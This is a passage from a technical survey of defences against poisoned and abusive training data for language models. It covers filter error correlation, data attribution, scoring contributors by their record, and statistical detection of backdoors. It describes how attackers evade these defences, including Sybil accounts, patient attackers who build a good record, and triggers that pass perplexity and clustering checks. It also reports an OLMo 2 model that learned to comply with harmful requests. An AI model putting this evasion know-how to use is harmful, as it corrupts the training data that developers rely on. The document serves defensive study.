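| | Abusive, flagged | Good, flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 4,750 | 19,900 | 19% | 95% |
| Two filters, independent errors | 4,513 | 398 | 92% | 90% |
| Two filters, correlation of 0.39 | 4,605 | 8,004 | 37% | 92% |

The figure of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which had nine language models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli did not test moderation, so the last row of the table is only an illustration, but the problem appears in other tasks too. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges checking labels for online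 shopping products were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

On Kohli's main dataset, hard examples accounted for less than 7% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Similar training is another likely cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models come from the same developer or are individually more accurate. A developer who picks the two most accurate filters available may therefore get two that make similar mistakes.

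Using different kinds of models helps a little. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any single judge, but Kohli's panel did no better than its best member. A second check based on different information, such as the contributor's history, is more likely to make different mistakes.

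The calculation also assumes that both filters are designed to detect the same thing. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared three toxicity classifiers on web text. Profanity Check flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective API flagged, but only 36% of those flagged by the third classifier, which was trained on online comments. Some of the disagreement must come from false alarms, but some reflects different definitions of toxicity. If an example were removed only when both filters flagged it, abuse that just one can detect would get through. Removing every example that either filter flags would catch more abuse, but in the worked example it would raise the number of false alarms to as many as 39,800.

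### Tracing unsafe behaviour back to training examples

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* reports that fine-tuning datasets often contain examples that weaken a model's safety training but are hard to identify from their text. A moderation classifier can miss these examples because it assesses their meaning rather than the effect of training on them.

In data attribution, the developer collects some of the model's unwanted outputs and estimates which training examples make those outputs more likely. Many methods turn each example into a long list of numbers, which may describe the model's internal activity as it reads the text or how training on the text would change the model's parameters. They compare each example's numbers with those of the unwanted outputs and rank the examples by similarity. The developer removes the highest-ranked examples, retrains the model and checks whether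 the unwanted outputs have become rarer.

Pan and colleagues, in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, identify a weakness in this comparison. Most of the words in an unsafe text are harmless. Instructions for hurting someone contain common words and ordinary facts, so their numbers partly resemble those of any other text. The researchers' method, a revision of their 2025 method DABUF, reduces this noise in both the unsafe targets and the training examples before comparing them. They tested it on finding jailbreak examples and on detecting gender bias. In both tasks it substantially improved existing attribution methods and beat the best earlier approaches, most of which used moderation classifiers. It needs only a small set of unsafe examples, so a developer can search for a harm that no existing classifier covers.

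*Concept Influence* (2026) found a similar problem with a standard attribution method, which gave high scores to examples that resembled the unwanted behaviour more in syntax than in meaning.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) tested attribution on a fault that nobody had planted. During preference training, the open language model OLMo 2 had learned to comply with some harmful requests if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, compared the model's internal activity for its old refusals and its new harmful answers, then looked for preference pairs whose preferred and rejected answers differed in the same way.

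In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with an improper request and the rejected one refused. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern when users praised chatbots for not refusing, although here language models had generated the data. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining made the harmful behaviour 63% less common, without lowering scores on tests of mathematics and instruction-following. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs reduced it by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics scores. Once Goodfire had built its detector, the search cost about $30 in computing time, compared with about $320 for another attribution method and $500 for a language model judge. Both alternatives reduced the behaviour less when Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, but did better when it removed only a small number.

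Attribution doesn't always have a clear advantage over judging the text. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that began to misbehave widely after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Attribution scores identified the examples most responsible, but so did a simple rating of how harmful each one was. The attribution scores also only partly carried over to models other than the one that produced them, so a developer may need to recompute them for each new model. Attribution did better in one setting of *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, where removing the 30 examples it ranked as most unsafe led to a safer model than removing 30 chosen by WildGuard, a moderation classifier.

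The developer also has to know which behaviour to look for. If the model has a hidden backdoor, they have no unwanted output to start from until someone finds the trigger. Goodfire tried grouping prompts and training examples to reveal unknown problems, and one group showed the model complying with more harmful requests. But the company does not claim that grouping alone would have uncovered the formatting fault.

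### Harmless text that filters remove

False alarms affect some groups of people more than others. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives the example of someone who wrote that coming out to their parents was the hardest and most freeing thing they had ever done. The language models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged the sentence as harmful, while Gemma-2-9B did not. A classifier that has mostly seen words for minority groups in hateful text can learn to treat the words themselves as a sign of hate. Ngo and colleagues cite earlier research showing that word lists also disproportionately remove text associated with minorities.

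Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how often filters remove mentions of different groups of people from web text. They found the names of people with Wikipedia pages, looked up their gender and origin, and counted how many mentions each filter would delete. The word list used to build C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from postcolonial countries and minorities, it removed 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. Profanity Check removed 0.89% of mentions of Western women and 0.21% of mentions of Western men. Perspective API removed 0.13% for Western women and 0.11% for Western men.

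Some of those removals may have been correct. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, and the researchers did not check which sentences were harmful. They also studied text about well-known people, so their figures do not measure how filters treat messages that ordinary women write.

Developers have tried few remedies and have rarely measured the results. Ngo and colleagues edited their word list so that it would not remove text for mentioning an identity, such as "asian" or "canadian". They then added their likelihood score as a second filter. Models trained on text that passed both filters produced less toxic text than models trained on text filtered by the word list alone, and did better on two language tests. The researchers did not report how much minority text the edited list saved. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed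 55 technical reports and singled out the one on the Dolma dataset because its creators checked their toxicity classifier on different English dialects.

HarmFormer's topical category is also meant to spare harmless text, but it had limited success on hate, as described above. Filtering for quality instead of toxicity doesn't solve the problem either. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained a filter to prefer text resembling web pages that Reddit users had recommended. It removed 45% of sentences but kept 69% of those that the toxicity filters had flagged.

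Some disagreements have no single correct answer. Members of a minority group may use a slur among themselves in a friendly way, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) concludes that automated moderation fails to capture how much attitudes to such language vary within and between communities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes data filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, but lists cultural bias, multilingual text and dependence on context among the obstacles. Developers can label doubtful text instead of deleting it, but someone still has to choose the label.

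At a minimum, developers can measure false positives separately for different groups and subjects, because the overall rate can hide a much higher rate for one of them. Suppose that 1% of the good contributions in the worked example, or 9,950, are about gay people's lives, and the filter wrongly removes 10% of these, or 995. Its overall false positive rate could still be 2%.

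## Judging contributors by their record

A contributor's other examples can help a developer judge a doubtful one. One thumbs down on a correct answer may be a slip, but 30 from the same account probably aren't.

Suppose that 1 user in 100 is a troll who deliberately mislabels 80% of examples, while honest users mislabel 5% by accident. If a developer checks one of a user's labels and it is wrong, the chance that the user is a troll is about 14%. If the developer checks 10 labels and at least 4 are wrong, the chance is about 91%. The hard part is finding the wrong labels without checking them all by hand.

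### Test questions and repeated labels

Labelling companies often hide test questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that a test question about preferences must have an answer that attentive people agree on and must look like the other questions. To find candidates, they chose the pairs of responses for which a reward model was most certain which one people would prefer. For the tenth of pairs it was most certain about, the model matched the human choice more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they tried.

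The researchers then tested 90 annotators on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Some got these hidden questions, and others got obvious checks that told them which option to select. In both groups, annotators who passed every check were more accurate on the ordinary questions than those who failed one. The gap was wider with the hidden questions, which made them better for identifying careful workers.

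Paid workers adapt to being tested, however. In the researchers' mathematical model, a worker gets a bonus for passing. With more test questions, the result depends less on luck, so a worker can safely put in just enough effort to pass. The researchers still recommend between a few tens and about a hundred questions, because a worker can game a very small set. Few chatbot users rate that many answers, and to test them this way, a developer would have to show them bad answers on purpose.

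Another common method is to have several people label each example and take the majority vote. If each person is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. But the vote counts a careless person as much as a careful one. Preferences are also harder to check because there is often no correct answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that researchers have found noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets.

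### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They were studying errors in patients' medical records. The method needs several people to judge the same cases, and estimates the true answers and each person's error rates together.

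The calculation can start with the majority vote as a first guess at the true labels. It compares each person's labels with that guess to estimate how often they make each kind of mistake. It then works out the true labels again, giving more weight to people who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. For each example, the probability that the true label is t is proportional to

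πₜ × C₁(t, k₁) × C₂(t, k₂) × …

where πₜ is the share of all examples whose true label is t, k₁ is the label the first person gave, and C₁(t, k₁) is how often that person gives that label when the truth is t.

Suppose one labeller calls a message abusive and two call it harmless. The first is right 95% of the time and the others 65%, and abusive and harmless messages are equally common. The probability of these three votes is 0.95 × 0.35 × 0.35, or 0.116, if the message is abusive, and 0.05 × 0.65 × 0.65, or 0.021, if it is harmless. The message is therefore about 85% likely to be abusive, even though two of the three labellers called it harmless.

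Keeping a separate rate for each kind of mistake is useful because people err in different ways. One labeller may miss abuse, while another may flag harmless examples as abuse. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the model over majority voting when labellers have different error patterns. It also describes an extension called GLAD, which estimates how difficult each example is, so that mistakes on hard examples count less against a labeller.

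Developers can combine the model with test questions. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labelled videos, kept the answers to a trusted set of examples fixed and used them to set each labeller's starting error rates. Its in-house experts had no record in the system, so they started with the equivalent of 50 correct answers.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to preference training. Each annotator could prefer either response or call a tie. They estimated the true preferences, dropped the ties, and gave more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. On a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, the share of ties rose from 12% under ordinary voting to 29% with their method, which means that many apparent preferences had rested on weak evidence.

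With DPO, the method raised a Llama model's win rate on a test of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%. When the researchers kept the extra weighting but went back to ordinary voting, the rate was only 42.5%, so the reliability estimates seem to have provided most of the benefit. But for a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B, the method lowered the win rate on the same test from 78.2% to 77.1%.

### Checking users' labels with a model

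Most users' contributions come without a second opinion, because only one person took part in each conversation. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict the users' labels and used the predictions as a second opinion. They were among the first to study how a chatbot could learn from a mixture of trolls and honest users, whom they call helpers.

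Their benchmark, SafetyMix, tests whether a program can learn to tell safe messages from unsafe ones when some of the labels are wrong. They took real messages from a pool of 30,000, of which 10% were unsafe, and assigned them to simulated users who each contributed about 10. Each experiment used only 200 messages for training and 24 for tuning. Half the users were helpers who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls of one type.

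To check the labels, the researchers used k-fold cross-validation. They split the training data into k equal parts, set one part aside, trained a model on the rest, and compared its predictions with the users' labels on the part set aside. They repeated this until they had checked every part. Keeping the parts separate matters because a model can memorise a wrong label it has trained on and then reproduce it. The check works only if most of the remaining labels are correct. Ordinary trolls reversed 80% of their labels and made up half the users, so about 40% of all labels were wrong.

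The researchers tried several ways of using the results:

- **By example:** they removed every example whose label differed from the prediction. In another version, they kept the example and reversed its label.
- **By user:** they removed all of a user's examples if too many of the labels differed from the predictions.
- **Combined:** they removed the worst users entirely, then removed individual suspicious examples from everyone else.
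- **Soft score:** they scored each example partly on its own label and partly on the user's other examples, and removed those below a threshold.

The table shows the final error rates on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, with equal weight on safe and unsafe ones. The last column shows what the error rates would be if the developer knew exactly which examples to remove.

| Type of troll | What they submit | No filter | By example | By user | Combined | Soft score | Perfect removal |
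|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary text, 80% of labels reversed | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master | Difficult text, 80% of labels reversed | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy | Ordinary text, 80% of labels random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe | Mixed text, all marked safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Mixed text, all marked unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
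| Gaslight | Only subtle abuse, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the combined method closed most of the gap between no filter and perfect removal. It found 83% of the troll examples, while checking examples alone found 68%. Its precision was slightly lower, at 54% instead of 57%. Removing whole users discarded too much correctly labelled data, because ordinary trolls labelled a fifth of their messages correctly and the training set was already small. With no trolls, filtering did little harm. The error rate was 4% both without a filter and with the soft score, and 5% with the combined method.

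### How the soft score works

An example's trust, f, is the probability that the held-out model gives to the user's label. If the user marks a message safe and the model puts the probability of "safe" at 0.6, the trust is 0.6. The score is

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

where g is the average trust of the user's other examples and α sets how much weight the example itself gets.

If α and the removal threshold are both 0.5, the filter removes an example with a trust of 0.6 when the user's other examples average 0.375, because its score is 0.3 + 0.1875 = 0.4875. It keeps an example with a trust of only 0.4 when the user's other examples average 0.9, because its score is 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65. A filter that used only each example's own trust would keep the first and remove the second.

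The per-example filter corresponds to α = 1 in the formula Ju and colleagues printed. Later in the paper they contradict this by writing that α = 0 gives the per-example method. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines the score differently, as the example's trust plus α times the sum of the trust of the user's other examples. Setting α to 0 in that version does leave only the example's trust, which may explain the remark. Anyone using the method has to check which convention the software follows, because the wrong one would make the filter judge an example only by its author.

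### When everyone marks abuse as safe

Every removal method raised the error rate against gaslight trolls, who submit only subtle abuse and mark it all as safe. The rate was 21% with no filter, 28% with the combined method, 31% when the filter checked only individual examples, and 38% when it removed whole users. No method beat the unfiltered rate, and the only one to match it kept every example and blended the user's label with the model's own prediction during training.

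Ju and colleagues suggest that the models had no correctly labelled examples of this kind of abuse to learn from. A model trained on subtle insults labelled only "safe" will tend to give the same label as the next user who marks one safe. This does not fully explain the results, because the method that removed whole users had a precision of 100% in this setting, meaning it removed only trolls' examples, and it still had the highest error rate.

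The failure matters because ordinary chat data often looks like this. A user who insults a chatbot usually doesn't label the insult, so a developer who trains on the unedited conversation in effect treats every message as acceptable. To detect this, the developer needs some trustworthy labels from outside the users' data.

### The BlenderBot 3 deployment

Ju and colleagues tried this on real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could rate each reply with a thumbs up or down and give a reason for disliking it. They agreed to terms that allowed Meta to release selected conversations for research but could untick a box to exclude a conversation.

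The researchers had three crowdworkers judge each of 527 user messages from 81 conversations. They mixed in a conversation with known answers and discarded the work of anyone who failed it. Since the users had not labelled their own messages, the researchers replaced the cross-validation models with an existing safety classifier. They compared its score for each message alone with a soft score that included the same user's other messages. The soft score was more accurate at identifying troll messages at several settings of α. This supports the basic idea, but the sample was small, and the researchers did not test whether a chatbot trained on the filtered data would be better.

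*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) followed up with data from more than 227,000 conversations. About 30% of participants fell into an adversarial group because a classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages in their conversations. Crowdworkers rated 45.5% of the human messages in this group's conversations as good, compared with 75.4% in other participants' conversations.

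The same people's ratings were more trustworthy than their messages. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers rated as good 80.9% of the replies that users had liked, compared with 76.6% of replies with no feedback. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback from this group was probably genuine. A record of abusive messages is therefore stronger evidence against a user's messages than against their ratings, so a developer may want to score the two separately.

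The researchers then trained reward models to predict whether crowdworkers would call a message good. They removed a user's ratings if too many of them differed from a cross-validation model's predictions.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' ratings, unfiltered | 80.7% |
| Users' ratings, filtered by user | 82.0% |
| Crowdworkers' ratings | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' ratings and filtered users' ratings | 89.2% |

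Filtering by user gained 1.3 percentage points. Crowdworkers' ratings gave much better results, with only about 23,000 ratings compared with 94,000 from users. The comparison favours the crowdworkers, because the test also used crowdworkers' judgements. Still, a developer with money for one improvement would probably get more from paid labels than from a better system for scoring users.

In training BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues discarded positive examples from users who had also produced unsafe ones. The finished chatbot gave good replies 94.4% of the time in a human evaluation, up from 85.3%. But they also used the improved reward model, a new safety classifier and a training method that discourages bad replies, so we can't tell from this result how much the user filter contributed.

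### Why consistent trolls can be useful

Cross-validation takes a lot of computation, and it can fail if trolls outnumber helpers and all mislead the model in the same way. In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) tested an alternative in which several users rate each message. Latent class analysis then sorts the messages into two groups by their pattern of ratings. Like the Dawid–Skene model, it estimates how each person tends to label each group.

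Ilagan simulated 50 users and assigned each of 200 messages to 5 of them at random. In the most extreme case, 90% of the users were trolls. When the trolls reversed 95% of their labels, the method recovered the true labels with high accuracy and always did better than majority vote. When the trolls gave random answers 95% of the time, the method was very inaccurate and sometimes did worse than majority vote.

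Ilagan argues against removing consistent trolls from the data because a person who is wrong 95% of the time is as informative as one who is right 95% of the time, once the developer knows to reverse their answers. Someone who answers at random provides no information.

However, the ratings alone cannot show which group of users is honest. If two groups always give opposite answers, the data looks the same whichever group is telling the truth. Ilagan settled this by assuming that the larger group of messages was safe, which is reasonable for replies from a decent chatbot but could fail in a small or unusual batch. The method also needs about 20 labels from each user, roughly five times as many as Ilagan estimates the cross-validation approach would have required. Computing limits prevented Ilagan from comparing the two directly.

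The finding applies to trolls who lie about everything. Someone planting a backdoor can label thousands of messages correctly and lie only about those that contain the trigger, so their estimated error rate will be low.

### New accounts

Any system that judges contributors by their record has to decide how to treat those who have no record yet, which at launch is everyone. Even later, many users leave little evidence. In the BlenderBot 3 data that Xu and colleagues analysed, only 31% of users gave any feedback.

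A score based on a few examples can be badly wrong. Huang and colleagues found that most of the annotators with the lowest reliability scores had labelled very few examples. Their scores were low because the estimates were unstable, so a filter that removed the lowest scorers would mainly have removed newcomers, who may have been good annotators.

One remedy is to start every account with an imaginary record, as *VGGSounder* did for its experts. Suppose each account starts with 8 correct answers out of 10. A newcomer who gets 1 of their first 2 labels wrong then scores 9 out of 12, or 75%, instead of 50%. Someone who gets 50 of 100 wrong scores 58 out of 110, or 53%, because their 100 real labels outweigh the 10 imaginary ones.

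But the second person could now open a new account and return to 80%. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025), a survey of reputation systems, calls this whitewashing. A lower starting score would discourage it, but the system would also ignore honest newcomers for longer. A developer can instead hold a new account's contributions out of training until the account has a record, which delays the use of good data without discarding it.

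### Many accounts run by one person

An attacker can defeat record-based filtering with a Sybil attack, in which one person runs many accounts that appear to belong to different people. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned examples in the data could open 250 accounts and have each submit one poisoned example and nine honest ones. Each account's error rate would be at most 10%. If honest users mislabel 5% of examples, about 40% of users will make at least one mistake in ten examples, so a threshold strict enough to catch the attacker would also remove those users.

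If contributors rate each other, fake accounts can also raise one another's scores or lower other people's. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a proof that no "symmetric" reputation system can withstand fake identities. In a symmetric system, no account has a special status, so swapping the accounts' names would only swap their scores. Roughly, an attacker can create fake accounts that copy the pattern of endorsements among honest ones, and the system has no basis for scoring the two sets differently.

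Systems that start from accounts known to be honest can avoid this problem. For training data, a developer could trust its own staff and paid labellers, then extend trust to users who agree with them. Related defences look for groups of accounts with few links to honest ones but, according to the same paper, they fail when fake accounts can link to honest ones easily.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested a defence that looks for participants who behave too much alike. In its simulation, hospitals trained a shared model by sending model changes instead of patients' records. When the fake participants sent identical changes, the defence gave them no weight. The model's performance score was 0.888 with 60% fake participants, compared with 0.889 without an attack. But the defence failed when each fake participant varied its contributions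 slightly. The fakes then looked less alike than the honest hospitals, which resembled one another because they were learning from similar patients. For the same reason, such a defence could flag chatbot users who ask the same popular questions.

Removing suspected fake ratings may leave few behind. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a live system in which accounts rate AI agents and blockchains record the ratings. The researchers looked for groups of reviewers whose accounts had received money from the same source. When they removed the suspicious feedback, the main effect was that many agents had no valid ratings left.

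Many practical defences try to make fake accounts expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that roughly a thousand votes could reorder the leading models in an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena. The researchers worked with the site's developers on defences, including logins, limits on each account's voting rate, tests for bots and detection of malicious users. Their analysis found that these defences substantially raise the cost of an attack. The site told them it knew of no real attempts to manipulate its rankings.

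AI makes it cheaper to run convincing accounts. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI survey respondent that passed 99.8% of the study's quality checks. How often AI respondents are used in practice is less clear. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a 2026 study that found little sign of them so far, though two of that study's authors work for Prolific. Better checks may help for a while. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a video-based check, compared with 17% of AI agents. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that open-ended questions can help, because AI systems tend to answer them in recognisable ways.

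### Patient attackers

An attacker can behave well for months and then use that good record to get poisoned examples past the filter. The soft score is especially vulnerable to this. Suppose someone has contributed 90 honest examples with an average trust of 0.9 and now adds 10 poisoned ones, each with a trust of 0.2. When the filter scores one of the poisoned examples, the user's other 99 average about 0.84. With α at 0.5, the example scores about 0.52 and passes the threshold of 0.5. The filter would have removed the same example if it had ignored the user's record.

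The combined method is safer in this respect because it removes a suspicious example however good the user's record is, though it also removes unusual but correct labels from reliable users. Developers can also give more weight to recent behaviour, or watch for a sudden change in what an account contributes. None of these measures helps if the poisoned examples look harmless, because those examples will have high trust from the start.

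Checking identities doesn't solve the problem either. In the health records study, the researchers let only verified institutions take part, which kept out fake hospitals. They then simulated genuine hospitals that behaved normally at first and began training on reversed labels in the tenth round, an attack the identity check was not designed to stop.

Attackers who don't want to spend time building a good record may be able to buy an account that already has one. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that researcher Leib Litman found Facebook posts where people traded worker ID numbers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. An account is worth more to a buyer if its record gives it more influence over training. Capping how many examples any one account can supply reduces that value.

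### Honest people who disagree with the majority

Most of these methods treat regular disagreement as a sign of unreliability. That is reasonable when a question has a right answer, but people also disagree because they know different things or have different values.

Suppose a small community uses a word as a friendly greeting, but most other people consider it an insult. A member of the community labels 20 messages, 8 of which contain the word. The member correctly marks those 8 as harmless, but a model trained mostly on other people's labels predicts that they are abusive. The member's other 12 labels match the model's predictions, so the disagreement rate is 40%. A filter that removes users with rates above 30% would delete all 20 examples, including the 12 that match. The next model would have even less evidence of how the community uses the word.

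Removing unreliable annotators can change the overall verdict on what is harmful. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the annotators with the most inconsistent answers from two preference datasets. This flipped the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers argue that many inconsistent answers don't express real preferences, so the new verdicts may be better. But the errors did not cancel out as random noise would, and a developer who filters annotators is also deciding whose judgements count.

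Inconsistency is a fairer test than disagreement with the majority, because a person with unusual views can still hold them consistently. A developer could show people the same question twice, some time apart, and check whether their answers match. This would help identify careless contributors without penalising minorities, though a determined poisoner would pass easily. The developer could also score contributors separately by subject, so that disagreement over slang does not discredit someone's corrections to computer code.

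### The privacy cost of keeping records

Judging people by their record means linking what they contribute at different times. Conversations that reveal little on their own may identify someone when a developer combines them. Unlinking chats from user IDs before training, as Anthropic does, protects against this.

A developer could calculate a score for each user before unlinking the data, attach only the score to each example, and then discard the ID. A broad category, such as low, medium or high trust, would reveal less about the user than an exact number. But if someone discovers a poisoned example after the ID is discarded, the developer can't find the same person's other contributions. Keeping a pseudonym for a few months would allow that search in the meantime, but would not catch an attacker who waits longer.

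Public datasets often leave out the information these methods need. Huang and colleagues also used HelpSteer2, which does not identify its annotators, so they grouped the labels by position. They treated everyone who had supplied the first label for an example as one person, everyone who had supplied the second as another, and so on. Their method still improved most scores, but they warn that this grouping may add noise. Grouping by position would be little use against a troll, whose labels could end up in several groups, mixed with those of honest people.

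Asking users to check one another's labels, as Ilagan proposes, creates a different privacy problem, because the labeled messages may come from other people's private conversations. Stricter identity checks, such as requiring a phone number or an official document, make fake accounts harder to create, but they may also drive away people who ask a chatbot questions they would not want connected to their name.

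## Detecting hidden poison by statistical traces

Content screening and checks on a contributor's record are unlikely to catch poison that reads like ordinary text and comes from an account in good standing. But an attacker usually needs many examples that teach the model the same thing. Each may look harmless, but the group may differ from the rest of the data. A developer can look for that difference without knowing what the attacker planted. Data attribution can't do this because it starts from a known unwanted output.

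### Surprising text

The simplest check uses perplexity, the measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The model goes through the text and assigns a probability to each word that actually comes next. For a text of n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

If every word has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Garbled text scores higher than fluent text, so the developer inspects or removes the highest-scoring examples.

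Checks like this work on poison whose author did not try to make it sound natural. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2025) ran an existing quality classifier on the poison from their experiments, and it rated every piece as low quality. They expect a perplexity filter to remove such text too.

Poisoned text can be hard to find even when it is not fluent, if the honest data is varied. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace and colleagues (2020) ranked 6,970 training examples, mostly sentences from film reviews, by how surprising they were. Fifty of the examples were poisoned, and many of those were not fluent English. A person who read the 622 most surprising examples, or 9% of the data, would have found only 18 of the 50 (36% recall and 3% precision). Honest reviewers also write surprising sentences, such as "appropriately cynical social commentary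 aside, #9 never quite ignites". In a similar test, *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) found that someone would have to read about 20,000 examples to find 80% of the poison.

### Training loss

Perplexity, as these filters use it, doesn't measure whether a response fits its prompt. For example, "This film is dreadful" and "positive" are both ordinary text, but "positive" is the wrong label for that sentence. Training loss can reveal the mismatch because it measures how badly the model being trained predicts the response from the prompt. Training works by reducing this loss.

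Wan, Wallace and colleagues, in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), tested a loss filter against their own attack, which used 100 mislabelled examples. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for two full passes through the poisoned data, then ranked the examples by loss. Removing the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss removed half of the poison. Retraining on the remaining data lowered the attack's success rate from 92.8% to 35.2%, and the model's ordinary accuracy fell by 3%.

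The result depended heavily on when the loss was measured. Before any fine-tuning, the model predicted most examples badly, and removing half of the poison would have meant removing 22.4% of the data. After six epochs the figure was 53.2%, slightly worse than deleting examples at random, because by then the model had learned the poisoned examples too. A developer who doesn't know whether the data contains poison has no obvious way to choose when to measure.

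### Clustering internal representations

Other methods, like some forms of data attribution, compare examples' representations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces when it processes an example. Examples that the model treats alike tend to have similar representations.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a model with a backdoor gives poisoned and honest examples the same label for different reasons. It labels an honest review negative because of the complaints in it, and a poisoned review negative because of the trigger. Their method trains a model on the suspect data and records each example's representation in the last hidden layer. For each label, it then compresses the representations of the examples with that label to about 10 numbers each and splits the examples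 into two groups with k-means. This standard procedure puts each example in the group whose average is nearest.

They tested the method on film reviews by adding a signature to some positive reviews and labelling them negative. The poisoned reviews made up about a tenth of the negative class, and the method separated them from the clean ones without error. It was almost as accurate on images of handwritten digits. Clustering the raw images was right only 58.6% of the time, so the useful signal came from what the model had learned.

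K-means always produces two groups, even in clean data, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues' most reliable check was to retrain the model without the suspect group and then have the new model label that group. The new model put 95% of the poisoned "negative" reviews in the positive class. When they removed a group of honest reviews instead, the new model gave every review its original label. A check that takes less computation is to compare the two groups' sizes. Clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while a poisoned class split into a large honest group and a small poisoned one.

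These were favourable conditions, with obvious triggers and at least 10% poison in each target class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that subtler patterns leave poisoned and honest examples mixed together. In one test in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), only 0.3% of the examples in the smaller group were poisoned, so deleting that group would have removed almost entirely good data. Conversations are even harder to filter this way because they usually have no labels to sort by. If a developer clusters them all at once, the two groups may separate English from Spanish instead of poisoned examples from honest ones.

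Even a defender who knows the trigger phrase may have to inspect a large share of the data to find most of the poisoned examples. Wallace and colleagues also ranked their film review data by how close each example's representation was to those of test sentences containing the trigger phrase. Finding 42 of the 50 poisoned examples required inspecting 1,555 examples, or 22% of the data.

### Spectral signatures

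Clustering has to assign every example to a group. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, instead look for the direction in which the representations vary most and score each example by how far it lies along that direction. As in clustering, they take one label at a time. The outlier score of example i is

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

where R(xᵢ) is the example's representation, R̄ is the average representation and v is the leading direction of variation, with a length of 1. Subtracting the average centres the representation. Multiplying by v gives the example's position along the leading direction, and squaring makes distance count equally on both sides of the average. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) leaves out the squaring and flags only high values. That can miss poison on the low side, because which end of the direction counts as positive is arbitrary.

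A planted pattern can dominate the leading direction because it shifts many examples the same way. Honest examples differ from one another in many directions, and none of these differences may be very large. The poisoned examples all share the trigger, and training strengthens whatever helps the model predict the label, so their representations move away from the others together. If ε is the poisoned share and d is the distance between the average honest and the average poisoned representation, this gap adds

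ε × (1 − ε) × d²

to the variance along the line between the two averages.

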